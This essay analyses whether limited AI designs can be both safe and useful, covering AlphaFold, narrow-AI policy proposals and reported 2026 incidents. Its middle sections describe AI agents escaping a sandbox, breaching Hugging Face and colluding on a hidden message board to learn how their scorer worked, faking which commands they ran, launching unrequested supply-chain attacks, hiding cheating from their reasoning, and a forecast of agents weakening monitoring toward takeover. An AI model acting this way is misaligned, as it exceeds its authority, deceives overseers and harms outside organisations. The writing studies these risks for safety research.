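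Medicines have been slower to arrive. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up to design drugs with these methods, still had its cancer drugs in preclinical testing and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year. Hassabis explained in the interview that a protein's shape is only a small part of the problem. Chemists also need a compound that binds to the right place on the protein without affecting the roughly 20,000 other human proteins. Only about a tenth of drugs get through all the clinical stages.

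### Two claims that AlphaFold tests

Superhuman ability doesn't always bring danger, though the dilemma can sound like a claim that it does. AlphaFold is far better than people at its task and has no means of pursuing a goal in the world. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was an earlier counterexample, but critics could call it safe and useless, which is harder to say of AlphaFold.

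Yudkowsky's version of the objection is about pivotal acts. AlphaFold doesn't disprove it, because knowing the shape of every protein doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. AlphaFold therefore falls inside the safe window if the required level u* is the transformation of a branch of science, but not if u* is a pivotal act, which even a cure for cancer from Isomorphic Labs would not be.

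AlphaFold should still matter to critics of limited designs. Their case rests partly on the general view that AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, and AlphaFold is a large exception. Anyone who accepts the exception has to explain why the tasks that could prevent a catastrophe are different from predicting protein structures.

### The case for building only narrow AI

In tests, general-purpose models have deceived their operators and attempted blackmail. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argues in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems won't misbehave in this way because they operate within much narrower limits. He is clearly right about AlphaFold, which outputs only coordinates and estimates of their accuracy.

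The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a policy built around such systems. He argues that AI becomes uncontrollable when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that people can get nearly everything they want from AI without combining all three. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for systems that have all three properties. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023, so a cap could stop the largest general systems without affecting AlphaFold.

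Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. He still thinks waiting is the better choice, because people could build more powerful systems later but may not get a second chance if they rush. He also warns that a tool is not safe just because it is a tool, and compares narrow AI to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

In Aguirre's plan, the caps prevent the catastrophe, as the ban would in a world that permitted only proof-finding AI. Narrow AI only has to supply enough benefits that people are willing to forgo the more dangerous kind. This greatly lowers u*, but governments would have to enforce the caps for as long as the danger lasted.

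Hassabis told Huge Conversations that, ideally, scientists would have developed AGI together, carefully, over perhaps a decade or two longer, and built many systems like AlphaFold in the meantime so that people could benefit early. He agreed with the interviewer that the release of ChatGPT changed DeepMind's course. The company had published AlphaFold 2 more than a year earlier, so one major success with narrow AI did not keep companies from racing to build general systems.

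### Whether skills stay inside their subject

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the approach extends to the tasks that matter most. They argue in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that an AI able to talk politicians into a ban would need general reasoning skills. Developers grow an AI through training and don't design its parts, so they can't build in a rule limiting these skills to the permitted task. The AI could apply them to any other problem, including how to escape its operators' control.

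They also observe that nobody expected economic upheaval when computers overtook people at chess, but ChatGPT made people expect it, and they think its generality explains the difference. They have found no plan that is both narrow and effective, and suspect that this is not a coincidence.

Two examples can't show that narrowness makes a system unimportant. Deep Blue had little effect partly because better chess has little practical use, while AlphaFold was just as narrow but far more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that AlphaFold matters only because millions of scientists use its predictions. That's true, but tools are supposed to work this way, with people supplying the general reasoning.

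AlphaFold also provides some evidence on how far skills spread. DeepMind trained it on fragments of at most 384 amino acids, yet it correctly predicted how a protein of 2,180 fits together. It often does well on groups of identical chains that wrap around each other, though it learned from single chains. It can even predict proteins that fold only around an iron-bearing molecule called haem, though its input does not include the haem. Its skill therefore carried over to neighbouring problems, but not to language or planning, which neither the training data nor the score required.

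The disagreement is about which abilities a task requires. Suppose developers wanted a system that could design molecular machines capable of preventing a catastrophe, but was no better than a person at hacking or deception. Optimists can point out that designing molecules and deceiving people seem to be separate skills, so training for the first need not produce the second. A sceptic would answer that inventing a new technology also involves devising experiments, writing software and recovering from failed plans, and that a system with these abilities could use them against its operators. Nobody has built a system that can design such machines, so AlphaFold can't settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people would struggle to tell whether blueprints for a radically new technology were safe to build.

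### Limiting subject matter instead of strength

We can state the crux more exactly. Let T be the set of abilities that a task requires, and D the set that a system would need to cause a catastrophe by itself. If developers can train a system that has the abilities in T and no others, it will do the task at full strength. It will also lack something it needs for a catastrophe, provided that

$$D \not\subseteq T$$

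that is, provided D contains at least one ability that the task doesn't require. For protein structure, D contains a lot that T doesn't, such as predicting how people will react. For persuading governments, T may contain all of D, and then making the system narrower can't make it safe.

Narrowness therefore differs from the other restrictions in that leaving out unrelated subjects need not make a system worse at its job. Fewer output bits, a heavier impact penalty or a larger q all tend to do so, at least once the system is doing the job as well as it can. An oracle limited to a few bits of output could not do AlphaFold's job, because a protein of 384 amino acids has about 3,000 atoms besides hydrogen, and describing their positions takes about 9,000 numbers. AlphaFold's answers are long, but people have little to fear from them because nothing in its training led the network to choose coordinates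 for their effect on the reader.

Narrow systems like AlphaFold contradict the dilemma's first premise, that tightening a restriction lowers usefulness and harm together, but only for tasks that are genuinely narrow. Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road, so Waymo is a weaker example than AlphaFold for Marcus's purposes. Even protein prediction benefited from a broader scope. AlphaFold 2 struggled with proteins whose structure depends on the molecules they bind to, and its successor, AlphaFold 3, also covers DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

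Aguirre concedes that raising autonomy, generality or intelligence very far tends to raise the other two. He also describes systems between the extremes. Developers could spend half a computing budget on general training and the other half on making the system excellent in one area. The general training would help with tasks like driving, but it would also give the system some of the abilities in D that a purely narrow system lacks.

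### Misuse by people

The set D describes what a system would need to cause a catastrophe without help. A person who intends harm can supply planning and an understanding of other people, so a narrow model may only need to contribute technical skill. Biology is the clearest case, because a model that helps researchers understand a virus or design a protein might help an attacker do the same. Aguirre would regulate most narrow systems lightly but thinks an expert virology system should face stricter rules, even if it only answers questions. He adds that anyone who can modify a publicly released model can probably remove its built-in safeguards.

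In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found some evidence of the problem. It reported that protein-design software could alter known toxins enough for them to get past the screening programs that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The team tested the screening without making the toxins, then worked with the suppliers on a fix that caught most of the altered designs.

Some developers limit these models by leaving out certain training data. When the Arc Institute trained its DNA model Evo 2, it excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. As intended, the model did poorly on those viruses. But the institute released the model publicly, and other researchers later found that further training on such genomes could give it some of the missing ability.

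Leaving data out makes a narrow model even narrower, and the first premise of the dilemma holds again here. Developing a vaccine and planning an attack may require the same knowledge of a virus, so a developer can't withhold it from attackers without also withholding it from vaccine researchers. The loss is small for a model whose users mostly study other things, but large for one meant to help with pandemics. Developers can avoid part of this loss by giving vetted scientists access to the full model, though they then have to decide whom to trust.

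### Narrow and general models in science

In *How is AI impacting science?*, Nielsen (2023) called AlphaFold 2 the biggest success of AI in science up to that time. Narrow models have since spread through biology. DeepMind's include AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome, which assess genetic mutations, and AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. In mathematics, by contrast, the hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came from a general model. These cases show that both narrow and general models matter, but not what share of science depends on each. AlphaFold's user figures count people who consulted one database, and they come from the organisations that run it.

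Narrow models seem to do best in fields with a large, clean set of examples and an exact way to score answers. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades filling. No comparable archive or agreed score exists for choosing research questions or planning experiments, so a narrow system has less to learn from.

Progress on narrow systems also depends partly on research into general ones. Hassabis described specialised systems as using algorithms that DeepMind was developing for AGI. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention, a technique for weighing parts of the input against each other that had already worked well in language processing. Jumper and colleagues also trained the network to restore hidden parts of related protein sequences, a task they modelled on the training of BERT, a language model.

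## Language models up to 2026 as a test

AlphaFold learned one subject, but language models learn from almost everything people write, so their developers can't make them safe just by leaving out whatever a task doesn't need. They rely instead on training a model to refuse certain requests, adding classifiers that block dangerous output, running the model's commands in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and monitoring what it does. For a language model, a higher restriction level r means more or stricter safeguards of this kind.

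People can read the record up to December 2026 as refuting the safety-capability dilemma, as confirming it, or as not yet testing it.

### Four years without a catastrophe

The case that language models refute the dilemma is that they have become very useful since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, without causing a catastrophe. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, reviewed two years of its results. Many models could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Some did better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Safeguards had also improved, and AISI's testers now needed several hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past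 all of a model's safety rules. None of the models had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour.

Models have become much more capable since then. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from a single model in October 2026, and another OpenAI model typically worked alone for more than 15 hours in one of AISI's hacking tests. Even researchers who investigate AI misbehaviour depend on AI. In August, METR had to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave most of the analysis to AI agents, although it described them as often unreliable.

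These achievements show that the models are useful by ordinary standards, but no language model has performed a pivotal act, which is the standard in Yudkowsky's version of the objection.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of four safe years would still be about 81 per cent (0.95⁴). The annual risk would have to exceed about 53 per cent for that chance to fall below one in 20. The models also changed every year, so the safe years of early chatbots are little evidence that a model able to break into a company's network is safe.

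This reading does have one real strength. It judges usefulness and harm at the same restriction level, that of the products people actually use.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the 898-task test, ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. It had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents gained control of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time,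 was mainly responsible, and some Sol agents also took part. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack, many despite recognising that it was outside their task.

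Most of the attackers had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but assumed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had got it in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained small tests in which an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran.

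The investigators could look only at events between 26 June and 13 July, could not question the main model, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential details. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. Several readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong thought these terms were too restrictive for the inquiry to count as independent.

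The breach looks like confirmation to people who think the dilemma is real. The agents pursued a trivial goal by unauthorised means, and together they achieved things that METR thinks none of them could have done alone. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that significant loss of control was already happening and could easily happen in financial markets too. OpenAI called the breach a warning shot.

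Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. AISI found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into the country's Medicare statistics portal. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

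California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 such incidents. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI rejected the claim that it systematically neglected safety and said that every large developer faces these risks. No court has tested the allegations yet, and the alleged incidents vary widely in severity.

### Stronger models and narrower releases

The July breach involved one unusual model in one badly designed test, so it can't show whether stronger models generally behave worse. AISI came closer to a controlled comparison in September, when it put three OpenAI models through the same simulations before the newest, GPT-6 Astra, went on sale. It counted how often each model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told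 not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

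AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour. It named simulation awareness as the main limitation of the results, because a model that notices it is in a simulation may act differently than it would in the real world. It still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. The test simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The table shows these results beside those from September, using figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

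| Model | Runs with an unauthorised supply-chain attack | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Failed every time |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Succeeded in every completed run, median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Succeeded in every completed run, median 15.4 hours and $168 |

AISI had expected the test to last for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The last column measures only ability, because AISI had told the models to break in. The middle column measures what the models did without authorization, which increased with their ability.

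OpenAI, by contrast, rated Astra as better aligned than Sol. When it replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI cautions that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI saw as good news may be a warning sign.

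The two findings may both be right, because everyday coding tasks and hacking tests give a model very different opportunities. A model can also become better behaved and more dangerous at once. The expected harm from unauthorised action on a task is roughly

$$P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times \text{damage}$$

Suppose a weaker model attempts something harmful in two tasks out of 1,000 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, while a stronger one attempts it in one task but succeeds half the time. The weaker model causes harm once in 10,000 tasks and the stronger one once in 2,000. These numbers are invented, and a higher success rate can't be the whole explanation for Astra, because AISI also saw it begin unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models.

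*Path to Astra* concluded that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after Astra had found and combined unknown flaws in well-defended software. So when OpenAI released Astra in September, it reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It then shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to the worry that present safeguards may not be enough for future models.

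In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter limits on risky hacking help and extra vetting for customers who want wider access. So even after the shelving, OpenAI found a level of restriction that it judged acceptable.

Most customers lose little when a model refuses to write attacks, so the narrower release seems both safe and useful for ordinary work. The refusals mainly hurt defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Karnofsky hoped that a limited AI could reduce the danger from other AI partly by fixing security holes. OpenAI can give these abilities to defenders it trusts, but it then has to rely on the model to stay within its task, which is where GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly fell short.

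### Capability, isolation and training

Under the dilemma, making a system stronger makes it more dangerous. A harm does not support this claim if developers could have prevented it with a better sandbox or better training, without making the model less useful. The incidents of 2026 mix such preventable causes with capability itself, and separating the two makes the incidents considerably weaker evidence for the dilemma.

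Some of the harm came from poor isolation. Anthropic's models reached real organisations because somebody had misconfigured a testing environment and left it connected to the internet. In the AISI incident, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the classifiers. The software developer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that the agents then attacked real targets. AISI agreed that its choices were partly responsible. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events in that incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the others came from another company's models.

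OpenAI's isolation failed for several reasons. It had tested its sandbox, but it had not run its usual monitors on the hacking tests. When it later ran them on records of the incident, it concluded that they would have alerted it more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident on 5 July did not hear about this. They had the affected software rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or did not act on.

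OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the safeguards matter a lot. When it gave a model the same instructions and surrounding software as ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A reduction of that size would have left only about seven of the 700 attackers, perhaps too few to organise anything. Customers use the model in this form, so the restriction evidently leaves it useful. This is some of the best evidence in the record for a safe window, though OpenAI measured the effect itself and in only one kind of test.

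Training and test design also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and METR found that some of them were impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded some agents that probed their surroundings for hidden files and shortcuts. Both this behaviour and unauthorised messages between agents became more common over one training run. OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

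Models from more than one company cheat, and not only the strongest ones. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often left it out of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

Safety training can itself go wrong. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although the agent never ran them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the text they read.

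Capability still accounts for part of the July breach. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, and a weaker model with the same motives would probably have failed. OpenAI's report describes a boat-racing program from about ten years earlier that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. It had the same basic fault, pursuing its score in a way its designers didn't want, but the only harm it could do was to lose a race. As systems get stronger, a given fault in their training does more damage.

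Critics of limited designs can say that they predicted this. Their opponents can answer that faults need not stay the same, and that OpenAI has since expanded its training to reward models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. If developers reduce faults faster than growing capability increases the damage those faults do, the risk falls even as the models improve. GPT-6 Astra's record is mixed, with fewer warnings in ordinary work but more attacks in AISI's simulations.

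Safeguards may also weaken as models become more capable. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. METR's investigation gives a small example. Its analysis relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent described a case of deception without making clear that the deception was malicious. A second agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR saw no evidence that either agent was lying. But developers who need AI to monitor other AI depend on the monitor's judgement as well as its ability. A LessWrong commenter also worried that agents might cooperate without any single transcript revealing it.

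The evidence for confirmation also involves a shell game like the one that Yudkowsky and Soares find in other people's arguments. When critics cite the breach against OpenAI's products, the harm comes from agents with weak safeguards and the usefulness from products with strong ones. A reasonable reply is that nobody can release a safeguarded model without first training and testing it, and OpenAI accepts that its protections must also work during development. On that view, the relevant restriction level is the lowest one at which a developer ever runs the model. OpenAI has raised that level, and since August it has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

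### Whether the models are strong enough to count

Current models may also be too weak for their record to count for or against the dilemma. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that could destroy the world, and acts that could stop anyone else from destroying it. On this view, neither a safe chatbot nor a break-in at one company tests the dilemma.

Some people who studied the 2026 models also stress their limits, though they were not writing about the dilemma. METR reported that the AI agents that helped it analyse the July transcripts had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra made large gains on its easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category.

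Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that today's AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Nobody responded to the attack on the simulated network, which lacked some protections that a real company might use. A mistake in its set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

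These limits were shrinking quickly. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By the following spring, it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Zero Energy went from impossible for GPT-5.6 Sol to routine for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model. Haigh described a significant step up and thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

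Anyone who says the models are still too weak should say what would change their mind. Otherwise they can attribute every safe year to weakness and treat every serious accident as proof of the danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, comes closest to naming such an observation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that the July breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that was typical six months earlier. She thought the next stage would be a rogue deployment, in which AI agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company. At the end of August she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months.

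She suggests that the agents could then bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control of its operations as employees handed over more of their work. If she is right, much of the danger comes from the systems' usefulness, because a company hands over work only to systems that do it well. One reader listed routes to a takeover, such as superhuman nanotechnology or a sudden robot coup, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Another understood her to mean that only the first step, the rogue deployment, would be possible by then. The fifty per cent figure is an impression, since nobody can measure how far away a takeover is.

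A rogue deployment would support the dilemma if it happened while the developer's monitors, sandboxes and other safeguards were working as designed. If it happened because somebody had forgotten to switch on the monitors, it would mostly repeat the lesson of July. Cotra's six-month forecast ends in February 2027, but the absence of a reported rogue deployment by then would not prove her wrong, since she predicted only that agents would be capable of one, and a successful one would be hard to detect.

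The dilemma would be weaker if a model working under full safeguards produced something that made a catastrophe much less likely, such as a method for aligning stronger systems, and outside experts could not catch it working against its developers. Ngo proposed faster alignment research as a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky thought would be especially dangerous. Success would therefore be evidence against Yudkowsky's view on a task where he expected failure.

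Outside assessors may soon provide some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will study whether the models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. However, Apollo can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

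Another part of the dilemma is the claim that a system becomes too dangerous before it becomes useful enough. The record leans towards the critics on this point, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking before anyone had shown that such a model could prevent a catastrophe. But the Critical rating covers severe cyber harm, which falls short of the catastrophe in Yudkowsky's argument, while a pivotal act is the highest standard of usefulness anyone has proposed. A fair comparison would use equally demanding standards for danger and usefulness.

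## Too weak for the task, or too weak against rivals

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with strict limits on its hacking abilities, most customers probably lost little. A critic could still call the restricted model useless, either because it can't do some job (task insufficiency) or because less restricted rivals will displace it (competitive insufficiency). The first criticism may be fair for some jobs and not others, and the second depends on what rivals do.

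### How the choice of task sets the standard

Yudkowsky sets the most demanding task. In *AGI Ruin*, he says people keep proposing to use AI only for some job that seems safe. He usually replies either that the job takes thinking so powerful that the system is dangerous or, more often, that doing the job won't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He adds that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't stop the rival.

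The reply about the rival laboratory makes competition part of the task. A limited AI has to prevent every later catastrophe only because somebody else will build an unlimited one. So the demand for a pivotal act depends on a forecast about rivals, even though it sounds like an objection to the AI's limited abilities.

In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few organisations had AGI. He thinks an agreement among the strongest developers to hold back would only delay the spread of AGI, because weaker groups with less computing power would eventually be able to build it too. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would prevent this.

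Yudkowsky also thinks that developers can't train an AI for a pivotal act by trial and error. If the act were burning the world's AI chips, for example, people would notice the failed attempts. The system would have to learn in safer conditions and then succeed at something far outside them. It would also be able to kill everybody, so its operators would have to rely on good design for safety, not on the system's weakness. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

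Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, replied in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks AI could well disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that an agreement not to build powerful AI would take international coordination that has often failed in easier cases. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up "free energy", his term for opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Security holes are a plausible example, since a hostile system can't exploit a flaw that an aligned one has already fixed. Christiano thinks these contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if no single one were decisive.

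Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent every year. The chance of getting through 20 years is then about 12 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk to 5 per cent and keeping it there raises that chance to only about 36 per cent. If research, demonstrations and repairs instead halve the risk each year, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 81 per cent, even though no single act is pivotal.

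Yudkowsky would expect the yearly risk to rise instead, as more organisations become able to build dangerous AI. So the disagreement is largely about whether many modest improvements can reduce the risk faster than the spread of the technology increases it.

Christiano also objects that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could dictate a new world order, and that existing governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is unlikely to win such restrictions, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

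Speeding up safety research is a less demanding task than preventing every catastrophe, and Christiano expects AI to do this before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that systems that suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes should come well before systems that can double the pace of AI research. By the time AI can double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He concedes that this doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't clear why AI systems would.

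Yudkowsky thinks weak systems could do some hard tasks. He asked Ngo to imagine aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People might then save the world with a shallow system that had memorised vast numbers of proof patterns and could search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He denies only that helping to solve alignment is much like this. Yet he also expects the first workable alignment method to be "98%" a matter of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't absolutely need. That would be a limit on subject matter, like AlphaFold's. The remaining 2 per cent would cover a dangerous topic that the task can't avoid.

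A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* pointed out that plans to use AI for safety research depend on stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. A developer that stopped there would need its rivals to stop too, or at least to be far behind. So even a system strong enough for the task may have only a short time to do it.

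If the task is to produce ordinary economic value, many limited systems, such as AlphaFold, are plainly sufficient.

### Critch on planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but concludes that no developer should attempt a strong one alone. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he sets out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

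1. AGI could cause human extinction if its developers don't align it very carefully.
2. Even if the first group to build AGI makes it safe, another project will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the two premises but not the conclusion, because the first group doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

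Critch also thinks an AI company does harm merely by planning to shut down competitors by force. It would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and as it grew they would begin to distrust one another. Employees change jobs, so competitors would learn of the plan, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the company obtained a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody could intervene. Critch wants humanity to have emergency means of disabling the hardware of an out-of-control AI, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build those means.

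In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many institutions could share the work. For example, several governments and companies could each design, build or install part of an "immune system" for AI, which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could knock out any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Under Critch's first post, another commenter wrote that people who favour pivotal acts are just far more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and aren't committing a fallacy. If so, the demand that a limited AI perform a pivotal act should persuade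 only those who share this pessimism.

### The cost of building and the cost of using

A safe design can lose to its rivals because it costs too much to build or because it performs worse once built. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) introduced separate terms for the two. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without completely throwing that lead away, and performance competitiveness if the finished system would fill the economic roles that people want AGI to fill. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) calls the first "implementation competitiveness" and connects both to the alignment tax.

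One of Hubinger's examples is imitative amplification. A model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and the process repeats with the improved model. Hubinger thinks that training on human language could be cheap enough for tasks that are mostly thinking, but probably not for fine motor control. Training could also become too expensive if the model rarely passed the overseers' checks for deception. The resulting system would work like a huge tree of people consulting one another. If hard problems require flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, the system will be too weak for them, even if training is cheap.

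That last failure would be task insufficiency, because the system would fail at the problem even if it had no rivals. Hubinger's definition of performance competitiveness covers both this and being outsold. So the claim that a design isn't performance-competitive leaves open whether an agreement among developers would help.

Other limited designs have drawbacks at different stages. MONA makes training more laborious because overseers have to judge every step. A tool is slow to use because a person has to approve each action, which is the basis of Gwern's economic argument for agents. Pure imitation may be less of a handicap than critics assume. Because of progress in language models, Christiano put the chance at about 50-50 that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI transforms the economy.

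### How much restriction a lead can pay for

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that the length of the tasks an AI system can complete doubles every four months for every developer, and that the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader's system can handle 16-hour tasks, the rival's can handle 8-hour tasks. The leader can then accept a restriction that halves its task length before it falls level with the rival. In general, a developer with a lead of L months and a doubling time of d months can afford to divide its task length by

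$$2^{L/d}$$

Delays also use up the lead. If the leader spends two months of its four-month lead on extra safety tests, a restriction can then reduce its task length by at most about 29 per cent before rivals catch up. So a developer has to consider training time and lost performance together, because both use up the same four months.

Now add an outsider, another four months behind the rival.

| Who accepts a restriction that halves task length | Leader | Rival | Outsider |
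|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| The leader | 8 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| The leader and the rival | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

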